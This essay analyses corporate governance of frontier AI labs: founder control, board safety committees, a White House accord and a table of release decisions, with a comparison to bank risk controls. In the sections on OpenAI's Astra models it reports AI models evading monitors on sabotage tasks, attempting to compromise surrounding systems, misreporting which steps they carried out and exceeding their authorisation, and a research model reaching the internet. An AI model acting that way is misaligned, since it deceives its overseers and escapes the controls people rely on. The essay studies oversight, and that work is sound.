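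Some shareholders have put proposals to a vote at Meta's annual meeting, asking for reports on AI risks or for equal voting rights. Shareholders other than Zuckerberg's companies hold 43.9 per cent of the votes, so a proposal he opposes fails even if all of them support it. The published totals also understate support among these shareholders. If he votes against a proposal and it wins 22 per cent of the full vote, it has received half of their votes.

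### The Muse delay

On 15 September 2026, three days after Dario Amodei called for slower progress in AI, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had postponed the launch of Muse by several months. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo necesario"* (2026) describes Muse as a personal AI agent. Meta used the time for safety tests and security reviews, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Zuckerberg added that Meta had not first asked its competitors to wait and had treated the delay as part of its everyday work.

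This is a company statement from Zuckerberg, who controls Meta. Reports of it don't include the original launch date, the test results or what Meta changed, and they mention no role for the directors. Launches are often late because a product doesn't work well enough, and an outsider can't tell how much of this delay was about safety. Zuckerberg also had a reason to mention the delay, since he was arguing that labs could look after safety without an industry-wide slowdown. Even so, a long security review is plausible, because an agent that acts on a person's behalf can do damage if somebody hijacks it.

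If his account is accurate, a founder can accept a delay of months without pressure from a board. He might have found that harder at a company whose investors could dismiss the chief executive. But the same facts also mean that Meta delayed Muse because Zuckerberg thought it should, and no director could have kept the delay in place if he had disagreed.

Zuckerberg argues that labs already have good reasons to be careful. He wrote that customers will reject agents that don't do what they ask and that companies face legal liability for harm, according to Asianet Newsable's *META's Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*. The first reason covers only some of the danger, since an agent that helps a criminal break into a bank is doing what its user asked. Liability covers more, but a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth.

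Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, called for independent oversight of the safety criteria for launches, according to Asianet Newsable. That goes further than Meta's known arrangements. Meta could meet this standard by hiring outside advisers whom Zuckerberg is free to ignore, or by giving someone else the right to veto launches.

### xAI inside SpaceX

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that the company had given up this status by May 2024. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of putting profit ahead of safety. Giving up the status probably changed little at xAI, because only shareholders could have enforced its duty to consider the public, and Musk controlled the company.

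SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's directors are therefore ultimately responsible for xAI's models, and they also oversee rocket launches and a satellite network. If an xAI manager disagreed with Musk about releasing Grok, the company's chatbot, the manager's final appeal would be to the board of SpaceX, which Musk also runs.

xAI's safety framework has changed in ways that an independent director might have questioned. Stelling, Murray and colleagues, in the 2026 version of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the February 2025 draft with the final version of August 2025. The draft committed xAI to letting outside experts test its safeguards, while the final version contained no such commitment. In several places xAI replaced "would" with "may".

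The draft had also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded those limits in tests of its hacking ability, and a month later xAI left the limits out of the final version. xAI had promised to share its evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which labs usually publish them.

xAI may have had good technical reasons for these changes, and a company can improve its internal practice while it weakens a public document. But it gave outsiders no clear justification, whereas Anthropic published its reasons when it dropped its promise to pause.

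### How twelve companies describe their boards

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each company received a score on each criterion, from 0 per cent if its framework did not mention the subject to 100 per cent if it met the highest possible standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers then weighted the scores and averaged them across four areas, one of which was governance.

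OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored 90 per cent on oversight by a board committee. Anthropic scored 25 per cent because its directors received reports and approved policy changes, but its framework named no risk committee. The other nine companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored 10 per cent or less.

| Company | Whole framework | Governance | Board committee |
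|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% or less |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 90% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 20% | 10% or less |

Naver and OpenAI both scored 90 per cent, but their boards have quite different roles. Naver's framework gives the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee, whereas OpenAI's lets executives decide unless the directors reverse them. Naver scored only 10 per cent on reporting risks to senior managers and directors, so its board may make the final decision without knowing much about the model.

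Most companies explained how executives decide much better than they explained who can overrule them. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50 per cent on their rules for going ahead with a model, and Meta scored 75 per cent. Meta also clearly committed to stopping development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor's model could already do the same, Meta could argue that the commitment didn't apply, and under its framework, executives make that judgement.

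The study scores companies on what they have promised in one type of document rather than on what they do, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. This may have happened to Google DeepMind, whose framework referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" although the company has described its two councils elsewhere. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind in the study, but AI Lab Watch, which looked at a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

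Some of the scores are also out of date. The researchers graded the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which predates the company's decision to drop its promise to pause, and the scores don't reflect the later commitments in the White House accord. For a company with a controlling founder, it matters more that the researchers based the board scores on what a committee may do and didn't mention who elects its members. Meta could raise its score by adding OpenAI's rule to its framework, but Zuckerberg could still replace any director who used it.

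### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Zuckerberg, Musk and Pichai signed, along with Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign.

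The one-page accord sets out four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers. The committee must also "ensure any issues identified are remediated", according to the text published in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

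The reporting line to the board could be an improvement. Under the accord, a committee would hear from outside evaluators as well as executives, whereas OpenAI's published terms for its embedded assessors include no right to report to the directors. At Meta, this would give the independent directors information that Zuckerberg had not selected. It would also leave them with a written record of any warning, which would make directors who knowingly ignored it easier to sue.

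The accord does not expressly give the committee power to delay a model. A director could argue that remedying a serious problem requires stopping the launch, but a chief executive could reply that a fix after the launch is enough. The companies are also largely free to choose who checks them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. A company might also designate an existing committee whose members know more about accounting than about AI.

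Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories wrote that it might later make sense to turn the steps into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies had now agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. The commitment on directors is looser, as each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance.

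None of the six appears to have announced a new committee by the time of that meeting. OpenAI and Anthropic could use the board safety committees they already had. The January date is a more useful test for Google, Meta and xAI, because outsiders will be able to see whether they name the committee's members, whether any of those members understand AI, and whether the auditor reports directly to the committee.

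The signatories also agreed to develop common standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body without government oversight, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information, 2026). Directors could measure their company against common standards, but a body that the labs control could not overrule a founder either.

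### Who corrects the founder?

There are good arguments for letting a founder decide. He can act on a bad test result the same day, without waiting for a committee to meet. He usually knows the technology and the company better than directors who visit a few times a year. Investors who want a faster launch can't dismiss him, so he can give up revenue that another chief executive would have to protect. If a month's delay cost a company $2 billion, an owner with an eighth of the shares would lose $250 million, but he could choose to accept that loss.

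A founder with a majority of the votes also has less reason to withhold information from his directors. In Adams and Ferreira's theory, a chief executive withholds facts because directors could use them to overrule him. If directors can't overrule him, he loses nothing by sharing the facts and gets better advice. If Meta's founder wants that advice, the company's directors could therefore be better informed than OpenAI's were in 2023, although they can do less with what they know.

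All of these advantages depend on the founder's judgement. His freedom from investors protects the public if he cares about safety and reads the evidence correctly, but it also means investors can't make him correct a mistake. A board can dismiss an ordinary chief executive whose judgement gets worse with age, wealth or flattery, but a founder with most of the votes stays until he decides to go.

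A committee can be useful even if its judgment is worse than the founder's. Suppose the founder wrongly approves 10 out of every 100 dangerous models and the committee would approve 50. If their mistakes are unrelated and either can stop a launch, only 5 dangerous models get through. The drawback is that the committee would also delay some safe models. And if its members get all their information from the founder's staff, they will tend to miss the same dangers he does, and the benefit will be much smaller.

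In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. He is writing about power in society, and he could defend his control of Meta by saying that it is one of several competing labs, so no founder's mistake decides the outcome for everyone. This defense is fair for mistakes that customers and competitors can correct, such as an unreliable product, but much weaker for a model that helps someone start a pandemic, because other labs' caution would not undo the harm.

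Meta has already shown that a founder can give up a little control. It created the Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its decisions about posts on its platforms, and agreed to follow the board's rulings on individual cases. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) argue that AI companies need oversight bodies that can make binding decisions, have secure funding and choose their own members. They also want published decisions and standards that a company can't change for its own convenience. Both are members of the Oversight Board and so have an interest in its reputation, but their conditions are sensible.

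A committee of Meta's or SpaceX's directors would fail the condition on membership, because its members keep their seats only as long as the founder wants them to. Zuckerberg or Musk could change this by giving an outside trust the right to elect some directors, as Anthropic's founders did while keeping half of the general vote. The founder would have to be unable to cancel that right with his own votes, or he could take it back in the first serious disagreement.

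## Which release decisions boards have changed

A board's formal powers protect the public only if they cause some models to be released later, with better safeguards or not at all. A board has changed a release if the decision would have been different without the board. Directors can affect a release without blocking it, for example by changing the launch date, the safeguards or the choice of customers.

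### What would count as an effect

Outsiders don't see what a company would have decided without its directors. The best evidence that a board changed a release decision would be a launch plan that the executives had settled before the directors saw it, along with a record of what the directors asked for and what changed.

Suppose a company planned to launch on 1 June, its directors asked for another test, and it launched on 1 July after repairing a flaw the test found. The directors clearly changed that release. But they would have changed nothing if the executives had privately decided to wait until July anyway, even if the minutes recorded a formal order to delay.

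No frontier lab appears to have published records of this kind, so the cases below are sorted by what is known about who acted. In a "board decision", the directors or one of their committees formally requested or ordered a change. In a "delay from questions", a launch was postponed because directors wanted more information. In an "executive decision under policy", executives applied a safety policy that directors oversee. The directors may have influenced such a decision by shaping the policy or by leading executives to expect a refusal. "No known board role" covers both boards that did nothing and boards that acted in private.

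### OpenAI's launches before it had a safety committee

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fluent paragraphs, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and other researchers had built similar models.

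OpenAI's research and policy staff explained the decision in public, and the directors are not known to have had a role in it. The staff had a good reason to release GPT-2 slowly, because OpenAI could not have taken it back once people had downloaded it. They also had little to lose by waiting, because OpenAI was a research organisation without a commercial product. The case is therefore weak evidence of what executives do when a delay costs them revenue.

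OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it on 14 March 2023, about seven months later. The company said it spent six months making the model safer and better aligned, and more than 50 outside experts helped test it. Much of that work also improved the product, so only part of the seven months can count as a safety delay. Microsoft had also been running GPT-4 in its Bing chatbot since February, so some of the public had access before the official launch.

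OpenAI reported in the GPT-4 system card, the safety document published with the model, that it had asked forecasters how the launch might speed up the race between AI companies. They predicted that a further six months' delay and quieter publicity would both reduce the acceleration. OpenAI launched without the further delay, and it isn't known whether the directors saw the forecast.

According to Keach Hagey, Sam Altman said the Deployment Safety Board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, a director, discovered that it had approved only one. Her question may have delayed the other two, but it is unclear whether they then had to wait for a review.

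More time might have mattered for GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later The Washington Post reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that staff had squeezed the safety tests into a single week and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

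The Wall Street Journal reported that an analysis after the launch had found GPT-4o too persuasive by OpenAI's internal standards. OpenAI's published rating of the model for persuasion was "medium", and its rules allowed it to release models with that rating. The rush may therefore have made the assessment worse without changing the result. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion to other policies, so directors who oversee the framework would no longer find this risk in it.

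Executives decided to release GPT-4o under the original version of that framework, which already let the board reverse their decisions. There is no sign that any director asked for another week. OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May, 15 days after the launch.

### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, these organisations could use it to repair important software before attackers had anything comparable.

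Anthropic gave up sales by doing this, at least for a time. But a large model is expensive to run, and a company short of computing power might have started with a few customers anyway, with the same security benefit.

No public evidence shows that Anthropic's new directors influenced the limits, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained its majority on the board in the same month. Executives also didn't need anyone's permission to take more precautions than the safety policy required, since such a policy only sets a minimum. Directors and trustees may have heard about the plan and simply agreed with it.

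### The pauses on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed Astra in two steps, for different reasons. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment, including some of Astra's training, while it better isolated its research systems and extended its monitoring. OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra itself might be dangerous when it first restricted its research systems after the break-in.

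That conclusion came on the night of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. The announcement does not mention the company's directors, though OpenAI could have contacted them in the few hours before it was published.

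OpenAI wrote on 18 August that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, four days before the company formally rated Astra as Critical.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first lab known to have slowed work on a model because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic had limited a release for a similar reason in April, but OpenAI's restrictions also applied to training and internal use.

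Over the summer, OpenAI permanently switched off the unnamed research model that had played a key role in the break-in, Fortune (2026) reported. The model had no launch date.

### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and then more widely to paying customers. It reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. The company has not published the launch date it had in mind before August, so outsiders cannot calculate the length of the delay. The release came 27 days after the first warning.

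OpenAI changed the model and its safeguards during the preparations. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to compromise the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none.

OpenAI reported these figures itself. Six days after the launch, it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how the second test related to Astra's training and to warn that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A director who approved the launch because of the zero observed failures might have wanted that warning before deciding.

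Astra also had a known weakness that OpenAI accepted. On the day of the release, OpenAI disclosed that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra sometimes evaded the monitors on certain sabotage tasks when researchers instructed it to. If the SSC objected, it did not prevent the launch. Its members may have decided that Astra's better behaviour in other tests outweighed this weakness.

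Executives gave the public explanations. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, told reporters why the company was restricting the cyber functions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also spoke to reporters about the launch and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". OpenAI's four announcements from 7 August to 3 September do not mention the board or the committee.

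The committee should at least have been informed about Astra. When the committee became independent in September 2024, OpenAI promised that company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations of major releases. By then, the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, which OpenAI released that month. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also testified about a "final review", so the committee probably considered Astra before 3 September.

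Public information does not show whether the committee approved the release, asked for some of the limits or merely raised no objection. Press reports describe the committee as having the final say, but they contain no evidence of how it used that authority on Astra. The pauses and the restricted release therefore count as executive decisions under policy.

OpenAI's silence about the committee is only weak evidence that the committee did nothing. An outsider might think there is a 20 per cent chance that the committee ordered part of the delay, and a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would mention such an order. If OpenAI made the same choice about mentioning the committee in all four announcements, its silence should lower the outsider's estimate from 20 to about 15 per cent.

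The Trump administration may also have influenced the launch. Its officials reviewed Astra before the release under a voluntary scheme that can give them access to a model for up to 30 days, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. Altman called the review productive, but the White House has not published the scheme's rules. If officials asked for restrictions, outsiders might credit OpenAI or its directors with caution that came from the government.

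### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps of a task it had carried out. The model also did not stay within its authorisation reliably enough.

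CBS News reported that the model was better than earlier models at persisting when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off, since a model that works harder to get around obstacles may also get around deliberate ones.

Mother Jones called the decision a cancellation, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay and traced it to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had voiced. If NPR is right about the origin, the staff found the problem and the executives listened, so a board could have helped only by making the executives more inclined to listen.

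There is no evidence that Paul Christiano or the SSC asked for the release to be stopped. The timing makes it possible, since Christiano had joined the committee earlier that month and is the kind of director who might object to a model that misreports its own work. But executives had their own reasons to stop the release, having spent the summer apologising for misbehaving agents.

Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra also hurt OpenAI less than a cancelled launch might suggest, because customers still had GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI could keep developing products on it. On 29 September, the company added a section to GPT-6 Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Directors who review only new models could miss such a product, as OpenAI's directors missed ChatGPT in 2022.

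In a separate incident on 20 September, a research model got limited internet access through a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It later built a control that can cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. Directors could still insist on approving the restart after a serious incident.

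OpenAI was under strong outside pressure by then. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had asked a court to stop the company from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. OpenAI might have cancelled the launch and halted the training even if its board had taken no interest in either.

### The cases compared

The table includes several cases described earlier. Where a company didn't say who made a decision, the second column lists the people who explained it or were in charge.

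| Model or decision | Known decision-maker | Stated reason | Delay and outcome | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI's staff | Mass-produced fake text | Almost nine months; full release | No known board role |
| Claude, 2022 | Anthropic's leaders | Avoiding a faster race | Held until a rival launched a chatbot | No known board role |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | OpenAI's executives | A research project on an existing model | None; launched without telling the board | No known board role |
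| GPT-4, 2022 to 2023 | OpenAI's executives | Safety and alignment work | About seven months after training; launched | No known board role |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | OpenAI's executives | Disputed whether it needed a safety review | No known delay; launched | No known board role |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's executives | Judged safe enough after disputed tests | None; launched | Executive decision under policy |
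| Two unnamed OpenAI models, by May 2026 | SSC | Not public | Length and outcome not public | Board decision |
| Other unnamed OpenAI models, by May 2026 | SSC, through requests for data | Missing information | Length not public | Delay from questions |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Cyber capabilities | No general release; selected organisations only | No known board role |
| Pauses on Astra, July to August 2026 | OpenAI's executives | Hugging Face incident, then cyber capabilities | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run; resumed | Executive decision under policy |
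| Release of Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's executives | Safeguards judged sufficient | 27 days after the first warning; cyber functions restricted | Executive decision under policy |
| Muse, 2026 | Zuckerberg | Safety tests and security reviews | Several months | No known board role |
| Halt to OpenAI's training, September 2026 | OpenAI | A model reached the internet | 11 days; resumed | Executive decision under policy |
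| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's executives | Honesty and staying within authorisation | October launch called off | Executive decision under policy |

Kolter's testimony is the only evidence that directors have delayed anything, and the reported parts of it don't name a model. For every publicly known model, either executives made the decision or no director is known to have made it.

A single document could change some of these classifications. If the minutes showed that the SSC made the limits on Astra's cyber functions a condition of its approval, the release would count as a board decision. So would the release of Mythos Preview if Anthropic's directors had insisted on limiting it.

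### Why the public record misleads

Directors usually act in private. Fortune reported that in November 2025 Kolter declined to say whether his committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing confidentiality. Six months later he testified to two formal requests for delay. Either the requests were made in those six months, or they were made earlier and he had kept them secret.

Companies also have a reason to present a board's decision as management's. If a company announced that its directors had stopped a launch, it would be admitting that its executives had wanted to release an unsafe model. A committee might therefore let the chief executive take credit for the decision, especially if it expected to need his cooperation next time.

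Executives who expect a refusal may also hold a model back. An executive might value an approved launch at 10 and a refusal at −30, because a refusal wastes time and damages their reputation. If *p* is the probability of approval, the expected value of proposing the launch is 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 75 per cent. Executives who think like this will hold back most models whose approval is in doubt, so even a powerful board may seldom have to refuse one.

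Other incentives make companies look more careful than they are. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that on 30 November 2026, OpenAI published an essay describing its September halt as a decision it had made that put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The essay also called for shared standards to keep cautious labs from falling behind. By then, California had sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general had accused the company of a culture that put growth before safety, ITPro reported.

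The halt could have been both expensive and useful for public relations. Calling a model too dangerous to release may even advertise its capabilities, and some AI researchers accused OpenAI of doing this with GPT-2.

Missing cases distort the comparison too. Companies announce many of their decisions to hold back a model, but outsiders seldom learn when a director asked for another test before an ordinary launch and did not get it. Not For Private Gain pointed to GPT-5.3-Codex, a 2026 OpenAI model whose release some critics say broke California's AI safety law. The public does not know whether any director tried to stop that release.

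### What risk controls did at banks

Frontier labs are few and secretive, so the best quantitative evidence on this kind of oversight comes from other industries. Banks publish far more figures than labs do, and they are a reasonable comparison because their directors also oversee specialists who can earn large profits by taking risks that other people don't understand.

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied more than 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies. They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. Most of the index measured the standing of the chief risk officer, including whether the company had one, whether the officer was among its five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The rest measured the banking experience of the directors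 on the risk committee and how often the committee met.

Companies with a higher score before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. They also had less "tail risk", which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by how far a company's shares fell on its worst trading days of the year. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

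These results don't prove that the controls reduced the risk. A cautious chief executive might both appoint a strong risk officer and avoid reckless loans, so the executive's caution could explain both. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting cultural differences between companies. They could not fully rule out that a change of attitude at the top altered both the controls and the loans.

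In a later, more discouraging study, *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (2021), René Stulz, James Tompkins and colleagues found that setting up a risk committee of directors did not reduce a bank's risk on average. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required these committees at bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets, though many large ones had already set one up voluntarily.

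Their explanation is that a good committee helps a bank take the amount of risk its owners want. It might stop one bad deal but give executives the confidence to make two others. A safety committee at a frontier lab could have the same effect, because executives may be more willing to build a dangerous model if they expect a competent committee to catch their mistakes.

The two findings are compatible because Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured the power of a full-time risk executive, while Stulz and his colleagues studied board committees that met occasionally. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose collapse deepened the crisis, had a board risk committee that met only twice a year.

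Expert directors don't necessarily make a company more cautious. Bernadette Minton, Jérôme Taillard and Rohan Williamson (2014) found that American banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis and performed worse during it. The experts may have understood which risks were profitable and encouraged them. AI researchers on a lab's board may similarly see a model's potential as clearly as its dangers.

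### How far the banking evidence applies to AI labs

A study of the 2007–2008 financial crisis suggests why a frontier lab's share price would be a poor measure of its board. David Erkens, Mingyi Hung and Pedro Matos (2012) compared 296 financial companies in 30 countries and found that those with more independent boards had worse share returns during the crisis. This was partly because independent boards raised more new capital, which made the companies safer for creditors at the expense of existing shareholders.

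Creditors would not consider these boards failures, although someone who looked only at share prices would. A cautious board at a frontier lab may protect people who have no financial connection to the company, so the benefit would be even harder to find in the company's accounts.

Measurement is also much harder for AI labs than for banks. Seventy banks observed for 15 years give about 1,000 annual observations, while five labs observed for three years give 15. Banks lose money on bad loans every year, but no lab has yet caused a catastrophe. Researchers could count smaller incidents instead, but a lab with better monitoring would find and report more of them and so look more dangerous.

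Banks also have outside supervisors who inspect their books and can order them to hold more capital. A risk officer who loses an argument inside the bank knows that a supervisor may ask about it later. Safety staff at an AI company have weaker outside support, because the government's review of Astra was voluntary and the embedded assessors work on terms that OpenAI negotiated. The same internal rules might achieve less at a lab than at a bank.

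The finding about the risk officer's standing probably applies best to AI labs, because it depends on how people inside a company treat one another, which isn't specific to lending. A bank whose executives picked their own risk advisers and could decide without them, as OpenAI's can with the Safety Advisory Group, would probably not have scored well on independence. A risk officer with a top executive's pay and rank, and the right to meet privately with directors, could give the SSC facts that the chief executive might leave out.

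Directors still have to act on the safety information they receive. Boeing's directors allegedly failed to do so after the first 737 MAX crash. A lab can test its arrangements before an accident by checking whether its head of safety has ever recommended against a launch, whether the directors heard about it at the time, and whether the launch date changed.
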